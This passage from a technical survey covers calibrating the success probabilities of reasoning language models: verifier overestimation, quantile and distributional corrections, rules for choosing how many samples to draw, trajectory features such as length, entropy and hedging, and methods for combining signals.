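Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst on hard problems and with weak generators. The effect of difficulty is clear for five of the six generators. The effect of generator strength appears on MATH-500, where calibration error was largest for the two Llama models, the least accurate generators. On AIME, by contrast, the most accurate generator, R1-Qwen-7B, had the largest calibration error. One possible reason is that a stronger model's failed attempts are more plausible, so the verifier scores them higher.

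The ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B is easy to achieve because the model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt, so always predicting a probability near zero would do about as well.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. If r is the verifier's score, q₁ is the success probability for the generator that produced the training labels, and q₂ is the success probability for the generator in use, then

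r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the first generator recovers from "12 posts" 60% of the time, the second recovers 15% of the time, and the verifier gives a score of 0.65. For the second generator, that score is too high by 0.50, of which 0.05 is the verifier's own error and 0.45 comes from the change of generator. More training labels from the first generator can reduce only the 0.05.

Qiao and colleagues observed both parts in a verifier for questions about images. When the generator was the one used to produce the labels, the verifier's errors centered on zero for familiar types of question but were much larger for geometry problems absent from its training data. With a weaker generator, its scores were too high on average on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

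### Why one correction for every score falls short

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust a score using only its value, so they can't correct errors that differ between kinds of problem. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true success probability of 0.85 on easy problems and 0.30 on hard ones, a correction fitted mostly on easy problems will map 0.9 to about 0.85, which is far too high for the hard ones.

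Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak generators on MATH-500, where most scores were too high, but typically failed on AIME. Qiao and colleagues report an average ECE over four visual reasoning benchmarks of 0.290 with temperature scaling, 0.280 with isotonic regression, 0.297 with histogram binning and 0.187 with the quantile regression that Park and colleagues proposed. A similar verifier had an ECE of 0.257 without any correction, so the three standard methods may not have helped, though that verifier was trained on somewhat more data.

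Quantile regression does better here because it retrains part of the verifier, which can then use the content of the question and the position of the step as well as the original score. Park and colleagues added small trainable matrices to every fourth layer and replaced the output with predictions of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time. They calculated the ECE figures in the table from the 50% quantile, or median.

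The training data came from 500 MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from each step. With 20 steps per solution, that would be 640,000 continuations for each generator. Developers need new data when they change the generator, because the success probabilities change too.

### The quantile loss

For a quantile level β, a predicted success probability r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

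β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

When β is 0.1, predicting 0.1 too high adds 0.09 to the loss, while predicting 0.1 too low adds only 0.01. This ninefold difference pushes the prediction down.

The average loss is lowest when a fraction β of similar cases have a success rate below the prediction r. For β = 0.1, that is 10% of them. To see why, let F be the fraction with a success rate below r. Raising r slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − β in these cases and reduces it at a rate of β in the rest. The two effects balance when (1 − β)F = β(1 − F), which simplifies to F = β.

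Predicting a low quantile of the success probability differs from predicting the average. Suppose the verifier cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of partial solution, one with a success probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. The average is 0.6, but the 10% quantile is 0.3. If a system chooses the number of attempts from the average, it will make too few for the half of partial solutions with a success probability of 0.3.

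### From a success probability to a number of samples

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one success with probability C, a system needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ C, or (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the rule that Park and colleagues use:

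N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.99, a system that treats a verifier score of 0.9 as the probability of success draws two samples. If the true probability is 0.3, it needs 13, and two samples include a right answer only 51% of the time.

| True success probability | Samples needed for C = 0.99 | Chance of a right answer with two samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 84% |
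| 0.3 | 13 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 19% |

The rule ensures only that the samples probably include a right answer. The system still has to identify it, and the derivation assumes a verifier that always does.

Park and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the cautious version of the rule. If a success probability falls below its predicted lower bound at most 10% of the time, the chance of success is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. This again assumes perfect selection, and it also assumes that the number of samples is not capped and that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A verifier calibrated on MATH and used on AIME does not meet the condition on distribution.

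### What the rule saved

The researchers tested the rule with a limit of 64 samples and C = 0.99. The verifier estimated the success probability from the question alone. The calibrated version used the 10% quantile to choose the number of samples, and the original verifier then picked the answer. The table shows accuracy for some of the generators.

| Generator and benchmark | One attempt | Always 64 samples | Rule with uncalibrated scores | Rule with calibrated scores | Average samples, calibrated rule |
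| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 58 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME | 7.8% | 18.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 62 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 62 |

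The uncalibrated scores were so high that the rule drew only 1.04 samples on average on MATH-500 and 1.25 on AIME. Accuracy was almost the same as with one attempt, so nearly all the benefit of sampling disappeared. Calibration restored most of that benefit on MATH-500. Across the six generators, the calibrated rule used 36% to 77% fewer samples than the fixed budget and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy.

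The rule saved little on AIME. The six generators used between 91% and 100% of the fixed budget, because any success probability below about 0.07 requires more than 64 samples. Three of the six were less accurate than with fixed sampling, by as much as 8.7 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the fixed-budget results appear to come from a single run, while the rule's results are averages over 100 trials. Each fixed-budget result corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60, as expected from a single run.

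The near-total loss of benefit is specific to the first verifier's extreme scores. With Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, the uncalibrated rule drew about 5.5 samples per question on MATH-500 and kept much of the benefit. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for the calibrated rule, which drew 6.7 samples.

On MATH-500, using a third verifier, ReasonEval, to pick the best of 64 R1-Qwen-7B solutions gave 62.8% accuracy, well below the 75.6% for a single attempt. When a verifier selects this poorly, drawing more samples makes the result worse, and calibrating the number of samples can't fix the selection.

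The rule saved more computation on AIME when the verifier could score partial solutions. Park and colleagues tested beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. For R1-Qwen-7B, one calibrated version solved 31.7% of the 60 problems with 45% of the computation used by the fixed search, which solved 13.3%. The difference is 11 problems, from one run of each method. The researchers also simplified the search by scoring only every fifth step.

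### Predicting a distribution instead of three quantiles

Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantile levels before training, and because the model predicts each level separately, its estimate for a higher quantile can fall below its estimate for a lower one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by using optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

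When the values are single numbers, the optimal matching between two distributions keeps them in order, pairing the lowest values in one with the lowest in the other. This matching gives a curve that contains every quantile and never decreases. A neural network learns the curve from the verifier's scores, the verifier's hidden states and the measured success rates.

A system can then choose the number of samples by averaging the chance of failure over the whole distribution. In the earlier example, where the success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the rule gives 6 samples with the average probability and 13 with the 10% quantile. The average chance that all N samples fail is ½(0.1ᴺ + 0.7ᴺ), which first falls below 1% at N = 11.

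Ma and colleagues tested the method on the same generators and verifiers. With the Qwen verifier, it reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH-500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their own version of quantile regression. The MATH-500 figures include questions from the training data. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the ECE was still 0.42 after correction, down from 0.77. These numbers cannot be compared with those of Park and colleagues, who measured a starting error of 0.51 for the same pair.

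The method raised Math-Shepherd's ECE on AIME by an average of 48%, and for R1-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Ma and colleagues say that the method depends on a verifier that already ranks solutions well, which is plausible but doesn't fully explain their results. In the earlier study, Math-Shepherd was good at selecting AIME answers and ReasonEval was bad at it, yet the new method reduced ReasonEval's ECE on AIME by an average of 33%. Math-Shepherd's scores for most generators were also much less inflated than ReasonEval's to begin with, so a correction learned on MATH had less to fix and could more easily make calibration worse.

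### Scores that come with a measure of reliability

Li, Huang and colleagues train a verifier to predict a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the verifier is surer of that score. The standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.20 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Training uses the count of successful continuations, K out of N, instead of treating K/N as the exact success probability, so the model can learn how much a label might vary by chance.

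The system samples solutions in small batches and stops when the lower bound for the best one exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. Otherwise, it goes back to a doubtful step in a competing solution and continues from there. On four visual reasoning benchmarks, it used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

Saving computation this way doesn't require the mean to be accurate as a probability. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, the same kind of verifier had an average ECE of 0.286, slightly worse than a standard verifier's 0.257. The predicted spread describes uncertainty under the generator that produced the labels, so it doesn't correct for a change of generator.

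Qiao and colleagues address both sources of error by training 20 scoring heads on one shared model. A small network gives more weight to the heads that seem most reliable for each partial solution. The method then favors lower scores by multiplying each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score. If two heads start with equal weight and scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the final score is almost exactly 0.6, because the higher-scoring head keeps only about 0.2% of the weight.

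This reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised the accuracy of choosing among 16 solutions from 55.0% to 56.5%. The ECE fell further, to 0.126, when the labels for the weighting network came from the generator used in the test. But the adjustment only lowers scores, so it would worsen the calibration of a verifier that underestimates success.

### When both candidates are wrong

Ranking candidate solutions always puts one first, even if all of them are wrong. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to recognize this case. It reads a question and two solutions, writes out its reasoning, and rates each solution from 0 to 10, so it can give both a low rating. The section on combining signals covers other verifiers, which read all the samples together or whose scores weight a vote.

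The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, which gave almost every solution a 10 although only about half of those solutions were right. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. The mathematics data contained 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions. For a rating v, the reward uses the probability

p = 0.1 + 0.08v,

and equals ln p if the solution is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. A wrong solution rated 10 therefore earns −2.30, one rated 5 earns −0.69, and one rated 0 earns −0.11. The total reward is the sum for the two solutions.

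Under this formula, a solution that is right with probability 0.8 earns the highest expected reward with a rating of 8.75, not 8. A developer who wants a probability should therefore use the formula to convert the rating instead of dividing it by 10. The scale cannot distinguish a 90% chance of being right from a 99% chance, because the best rating for both is 10.

During training, the verifier became better at recognizing pairs in which both solutions were wrong. This matters because Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the same wrong answer on problems where it failed all 16 attempts, so agreement would be high, but the verifier can still reject both solutions.

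Garg and colleagues used the verifier's judgments to decide when to sample again. The system generates two solutions and draws more only if the verifier judges both wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens used by a majority vote. However, the test included only 30 problems. The rule also fails if the verifier accepts a wrong solution, because the system then stops sampling. The training data excluded proofs and mathematics questions without a single numerical answer, so the results provide little evidence of how well the verifier would judge open-ended reasoning.

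## Features of how the reasoning unfolds

Verifiers can rank answers well, but someone has to train and run them. Trajectory features usually take less compute, but hard questions tend to produce long, hesitant traces, so a feature may measure only how hard the question was.

The table defines one feature of each kind. The last two apply to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web search or a booking system.

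| What it measures | Feature | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Trace length | Number of tokens in the trace |
| Course of uncertainty | Entropy rises | Number of steps where Hₖ₊₁ > Hₖ + 0.01 |
| Changes of provisional answer | Answer changes | Number of steps where Aₖ₊₁ differs from Aₖ |
| Wording | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Hedging phrases / (checking phrases + 1) |
| Repetition | Repetition score | Highest value, over recent messages, of similarity in meaning × overlap in words |
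| Mismatch with a tool result | Coherence gap | 1 − similarity in meaning between the action and the result |

Here Hₖ is the entropy of several answers sampled after step k, and Aₖ is the most common of those answers.

### Trace length

Wrong traces tend to be longer, even when the question is the same. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems, leaving out problems where all ten were right or all were wrong. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,910 tokens for one with 7 billion. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison was within one problem.

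Length can predict errors even in models without reasoning training. Devic and colleagues had attributed the signal to that training because length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. Althoubi reproduced their multiple-choice results but found no such difference on open-ended mathematics when the same Qwen3 models answered with and without reasoning. Length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, and its best result came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that the answer format explains the discrepancy.

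On some tasks, longer traces are slightly better. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) divided each model's traces into four groups by length. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.58 in the longest. The correlation with length was statistically significant for only two models, and below 0.2 for both. Treating long traces as risky would be useless or slightly harmful on this task.

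Models also differ in how much they usually write, so when their traces are pooled, a long trace may come from a wordy model rather than an uncertain one. *U-Space* (2026) found a second peak in the trace lengths on TriviaQA for this reason, and the trace lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. It also tested whether other uncertainty scores depend on length. With the question and answer fixed, it inserted reasoning text that should not affect certainty. Some scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens.

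### Whether answer entropy ever rises

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures how the spread of possible answers changes during a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times and calculated the entropy of the five final answers, rather than next-token entropy.

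Suppose the five answers split 2–2–1 after the first step, then 3–2, then 4–1, and finally all agree. The entropies are 1.05, 0.67, 0.50 and 0. If the two middle entropies are swapped, the total fall is still 1.05, but the entropy now rises once, from 0.50 to 0.67. Zhao calls a solution monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

Of the 221 monotone solutions, 68.8% were right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness (Spearman rank correlation of −0.06).

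The definition of monotone may help explain this contrast. A solution counts as monotone even if its entropy stays flat, as it does when all five sampled answers agree after every step. That is most likely on an easy question, and the total fall in entropy is then zero. Wrong solutions had a larger average fall than right ones, 0.68 compared with 0.59.

Zhao repeated the test on larger sets, where accuracy also declined with each rise in entropy.

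| Test | Share monotone | Accuracy, no rises | Accuracy, one rise | Accuracy, two rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 300 problems | 73.7% | 68.8% | 50.8% | 28.6% (two or more) |
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 68.1% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 43.4% | 24.2% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. In three further runs with different random seeds, monotone solutions were more accurate by 5.2 to 13.8 points, well below the original 21.9. Overall accuracy was 63% in the first test, which used a random sample of 300 GSM8K problems, but about 90% on the full set. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so something else in the setup probably changed.

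Solutions with more steps have more opportunities for entropy to rise. Zhao found that monotone solutions still had about 2.4 times the odds of being right after controlling for solution length, question length and agreement among three attempts. But for deciding which questions to answer, preferring shorter solutions had almost the same area under the risk–coverage curve, 0.310 compared with 0.311. Checking agreement among three full attempts took 831 tokens per problem and gave 70.6% accuracy when the system answered 73.7% of the questions, while the entropy method took about 1,500 tokens and gave 68.8% accuracy.

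Entropy can also miss a change in the provisional answer. In the fence problem, four of the five sampled answers might be 12 after one step, and four might be 13 after the next. The entropy is 0.50 both times, but the most common answer has changed. Counting answer changes would catch this. The section on stopping a trace early describes a trained rule that uses answer stability.

### Slope and level of token uncertainty

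Token probabilities can describe how a trace unfolds, with no need to sample extra answers. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) calculated three measures at each position. The first was token entropy. The second was p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the written token; it is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.02 when p is 0.98. The third used gradients to estimate how sensitive p is to small changes in the model's parameters.

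They summarized each measure by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to its values, and how well that line fits. They did the same for uncertainty about the final answer, which gave 30 features in total. A logistic regression used these features to predict correctness. The table shows the regression's AUROC on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, alongside the AUROC of self-certainty averaged over the trace.

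| Model | GSM8K, 30 features | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, 30 features | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

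The features worked well on GSM8K, where the AUROC reached 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. This is promising for early detection, though 300 tokens may be a large part of a short arithmetic solution. On ProntoQA, however, two of the five results were close to chance. The researchers removed traces that never produced an answer, which made up about 10% of the traces from the two reasoning models. A deployed system would have to count these as failures.

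Uncertainty generally fell more steeply in correct traces than in wrong ones. For Llama 3.1, it followed a straight line more closely in correct traces than in wrong ones, but the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. A weight on linearity learned from one kind of model could therefore push predictions in the wrong direction for another.

A single step is much less informative than the whole trace. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much average token entropy fell from one step to the next in mathematics solutions whose steps humans had labelled. Across five models, the fall distinguished correct steps from first errors with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.53. Entropy did fall further in correct traces when averaged over many solutions, but averages can differ clearly even when individual traces overlap.

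### Hedging and self-checking words

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, look for signs of doubt in the text of a reasoning trace. They divide the number of hedging phrases, such as "not sure", by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". A trace with six hedging phrases scores 6 if it has no checking phrases and 2 if it has two.

The wording that expresses doubt varies between models, so the researchers built separate phrase lists for each one. They started with words that several language models associated with doubt or checking. They then searched 90 unlabeled traces from each model for phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least nine traces. They kept the phrases whose meaning was clearly closer to one starting list than to the other.

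One study tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (which covers many academic subjects) and BBH (a varied set of reasoning tasks). Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedging phrases, and 96.1% of those ended in the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. The absence of hedging is therefore a strong signal that an answer is right, but it applies to only a quarter of the traces.

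The share of traces without hedging depends heavily on the model. It was 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 98.1% accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was only 0.9%, or seven traces, of which four were right. For these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. Claude and Grok together supplied 60% of all the traces without hedging. A provider that changed how it writes summaries could therefore change the signal without changing how reliable the answers are. Pandey and colleagues did not test models or prompts that suppress hedging.

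The researchers also checked the 54 hedge-free traces that the benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed 46 to grading errors or ambiguous questions, and counting those as correct would raise accuracy to 99.4%. But they did not check the 1,330 answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the figure.

The full SELFDOUBT score combines verbalized confidence with the hedging ratio. It converts each to a number of standard deviations from its average, then subtracts the ratio from the confidence, so higher scores are better. Its mean AUROC over 21 model-benchmark pairs was 0.790, compared with 0.751 for the ratio alone, 0.745 for verbalized confidence alone and 0.741 for semantic entropy from ten samples. The score would still need calibration to serve as an estimate of failure risk.

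### Repetition and tool results in agents

An agent can fail by repeating an action or misreading a tool's result, even if it assigns high probabilities to every token it writes. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) designed features to detect such failures and tested them on τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests in areas such as retail and air travel.

To measure repetition, TRACER compares each agent message with recent ones. It multiplies their similarity in meaning by the fraction of their content words they share. Two messages with a similarity of 0.9 that share eight of ten distinct content words score 0.72. If they share only two of ten, as they might when the agent works through a list of different orders, the score drops to 0.18.

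For tool use, TRACER estimates failure as 1 minus the similarity between the action and its result. This measure is rough because a successful request and its result may use very different language, while an error message may repeat the words of the request.

TRACER sets the risk of each step to the highest of its weighted component scores. One of these scores is the average negative log-probability of the step's less predictable content words. TRACER then combines the average risk of the riskiest steps with the highest step risk. If 19 of 20 steps have a risk of 0.1 and one has a risk of 0.9, the average over all steps is 0.14, but the average of the top two is 0.5. Weighting that average and the maximum equally gives a score of 0.7.

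Tayebati and colleagues report that TRACER improved AUROC by up to 37.1% over other methods, but those methods may be easy to beat on this benchmark. In a preliminary test reported in *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks. Sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301, so successful runs tended to have lower probabilities than failed ones. Ranking lower-probability runs as more likely to succeed would have given 0.795 and 0.699.

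### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, combined many trajectory features into a probability that an agent's answer is right. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, calculates 48 features from the token probabilities:

- 19 describe change, such as the difference in average token confidence between the first and last steps, or the standard deviation of its changes from step to step.
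- 14 describe the first or last step.
- 10 describe stability across the whole run.
- 5 describe structure, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens in each.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and predicts

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))).

The 48 weights could easily overfit the few hundred training examples per benchmark, so training penalizes large weights. One version penalizes the sum of squared weights and keeps every feature. The reduced version penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.

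The researchers tested the method on eight benchmarks of 165 to 500 questions each, using five-fold cross-validation. These results are for the reduced version.

| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH-500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA, without answer options | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
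| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

Both ECE and AUROC were lowest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult expert questions. It is therefore useful to compare the results with a constant prediction equal to the agent's accuracy, which would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

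The paper's results allow an estimate of how often the agent was right. The Brier score equals the squared difference between average score and accuracy, plus the variance of the individual errors. The average token confidence in the agent's last step had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. If almost all of those scores were too high, the average score exceeded accuracy by 0.686, which leaves a variance of 0.561 − 0.686², or about 0.09. If the scores also varied little, the variance is roughly a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, so the agent was right about 10% of the time.

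Giving every answer a probability of 0.10 would therefore produce an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, essentially the same as the trained method's. Only the method's AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.5 for a constant prediction, shows that the features added information. On GPQA, a constant prediction would have a Brier score of about 0.23, compared with 0.213 for the method, so the features helped more there.

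Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one benchmark works on another. The table compares transfer with training on the target benchmark, for an agent that uses GPT-4.1 as its language model.

| Training → test benchmark | ECE, transfer | ECE, direct | AUROC, transfer | AUROC, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
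| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

When the model was transferred from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam, its ranking held up but its ECE rose to 0.504. This is probably because the agent was right far more often on MMLU-Pro, so the model learned to predict high probabilities of success. A developer could correct much of the calibration error with some labeled questions from the new task.

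Training on seven benchmarks together gave a lower ECE on GAIA, a set of multistep tasks for AI assistants, than training on GAIA directly (0.118 compared with 0.142). But it gave a worse AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686) and a slightly worse Brier score (0.245 compared with 0.233). Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

### What the features add to length and difficulty

When Zhang and colleagues pooled seven benchmarks, the five structural features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. This comparison may understate the role of length, because some of the other features also depend on it. For example, the feature they call attention entropy is the entropy of each token's share of the total confidence in its step. If all tokens have the same confidence, it equals the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and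 6.9 for 1,000. Its average over the steps was among the five most important features in 15 of 40 training runs, more often than any other feature.

Pooling also inflates these figures, since the agent almost always fails on some benchmarks and usually succeeds on others. The AUROC of 0.843 is higher than any the reduced version achieved on a single benchmark.

SELFDOUBT's results allow a more direct comparison with length. The table averages AUROC over its seven models.

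| Score | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.751 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.738 |
| Length and verbalized confidence | 0.763 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and verbalized confidence) | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.772 |

The hedging ratio was clearly better than length on BBH and MMLU-Pro but slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond, where the combined score also did better with length in place of the ratio. Across all three benchmarks, SELFDOUBT's advantage over length and verbalized confidence was not statistically significant.

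These tests used one trace per question for each model, so they can't show whether hedging helps choose between two attempts at the same question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length and the individual question. On the H-ARC reasoning tasks, right answers had 0.44 fewer hedging words per 1,000 characters than wrong ones. On a second set of tasks, Cortes, the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong answers contained more repeated phrases on Cortes, but not on H-ARC. Hedging and repetition can therefore add information beyond length and difficulty, but which one does depends on the task.

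Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, measure how a trace moves between broad plans and fine details. A language model compares pairs of passages by level of detail, and a statistical model converts these comparisons into a score for each passage. A classifier then predicts failure from the shape of the curve these scores form, with an AUROC of 0.89 for a software engineering agent.

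DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each problem in FrontierScience Olympiad, a set of science problems. Using the classifier to reject weak attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to about 83%. The method beat a length-only baseline at every level of coverage. However, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report negative results on GPQA-Diamond and on traces from Qwen3-30B.

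## Combining the signals into one probability

The signals fail in different ways. Agreement doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats across samples, verifier scores are too high on hard problems, and many trajectory features mostly reflect length or difficulty. A combiner is a rule or fitted model that turns several signals into one probability. It can use these differences, but it must also account for the information that the signals share.

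### The procedure

1. Choose the event and label it. A system that returns the majority answer from eight attempts needs a label for that majority answer, not for each attempt. (A system that stops reasoning early needs a label for whether stopping is safe, which a later section covers.)
2. Compute the signals under the settings that the finished system will use, including the temperature and the number of attempts.
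3. Put the signals on comparable scales.
4. Fit the combiner on one set of labeled questions.
5. Recalibrate its output on a second set, using one of the standard corrections.
6. Test the result on a third set.

The sets must be separate because a combiner usually does better on the questions it was fitted to than on new ones, so a correction fitted on those same questions would be too small. A developer who tries several combiners should also choose among them before using the third set, since the best of several test results is partly luck.

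All attempts at a question belong in the same set. Otherwise, a flexible combiner can learn to recognize the question during fitting, and its test result will look too good.

The signals' scales matter because entropy may run from 0 to 2 nats while length runs to tens of thousands of tokens. The usual remedy is to subtract each signal's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the fitting set. Log-odds are often a better scale for signals that are already probabilities, because the log-odds contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up. Unanimous agreement has infinite log-odds, but adding one imaginary vote for and one against keeps the value finite. Eight matching answers out of eight then count as 9/10, with log-odds of 2.20.

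### When two signals carry the same information

Suppose half of all answers are right, and a signal reads "right" for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer with a "right" reading is then four times as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose a second signal is equally accurate. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when both signals read "right".

| Relation between the signals | Share of right answers with both readings | Share of wrong answers with both readings | Odds | Probability of being right |
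| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent given the outcome | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The second always copies the first | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The important correlation is between signals given the outcome. Any two good signals are correlated overall, because both tend to be high for right answers. The second signal is less valuable when it is wrong on the same answers as the first.

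Logistic regression learns the overlap from labeled examples. It models the log-odds of a right answer as

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where b holds the prior odds (zero here) and each x is +ln 4 for a reading of "right" and −ln 4 for "wrong". With enough data, it learns weights of 1 and 1 if the signals are independent and about 0.65 each if the second copies the first half the time. If the second is always a copy, only the sum of the weights matters, and it is 1.

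Averaging the two probabilities with hand-set weights gives 0.80 in all three cases, and adding their log-odds gives 0.94. Recalibration can fix either number here because both rules rank the answers correctly.

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't fix an average that ranks answers wrongly because it counts one signal twice. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and a developer averages the probabilities from signal A, a copy of A, and an independent signal B. A's readings are correct by odds of 4 to 1, and B's by 6 to 1. When A reads "right" and B reads "wrong", the true probability that the answer is right is 0.40, but the average is 0.58. When the readings are reversed, the true probability is 0.60 but the average is 0.42, so the average ranks the answers less likely to be right above the others. Developers can easily create this overlap by accident,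 because trace length, summed entropy and the count of divergent tokens tend to rise together.

### Four kinds of combiner

In the table, a is agreement, v is verbalized confidence, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns log-odds into a probability.

| Combiner | Formula | Labeled data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weighted average | λa + (1 − λ)v | None for ranking; a calibration set for a probability |
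| Logistic regression | σ(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ) | Often a few hundred questions for a few signals |
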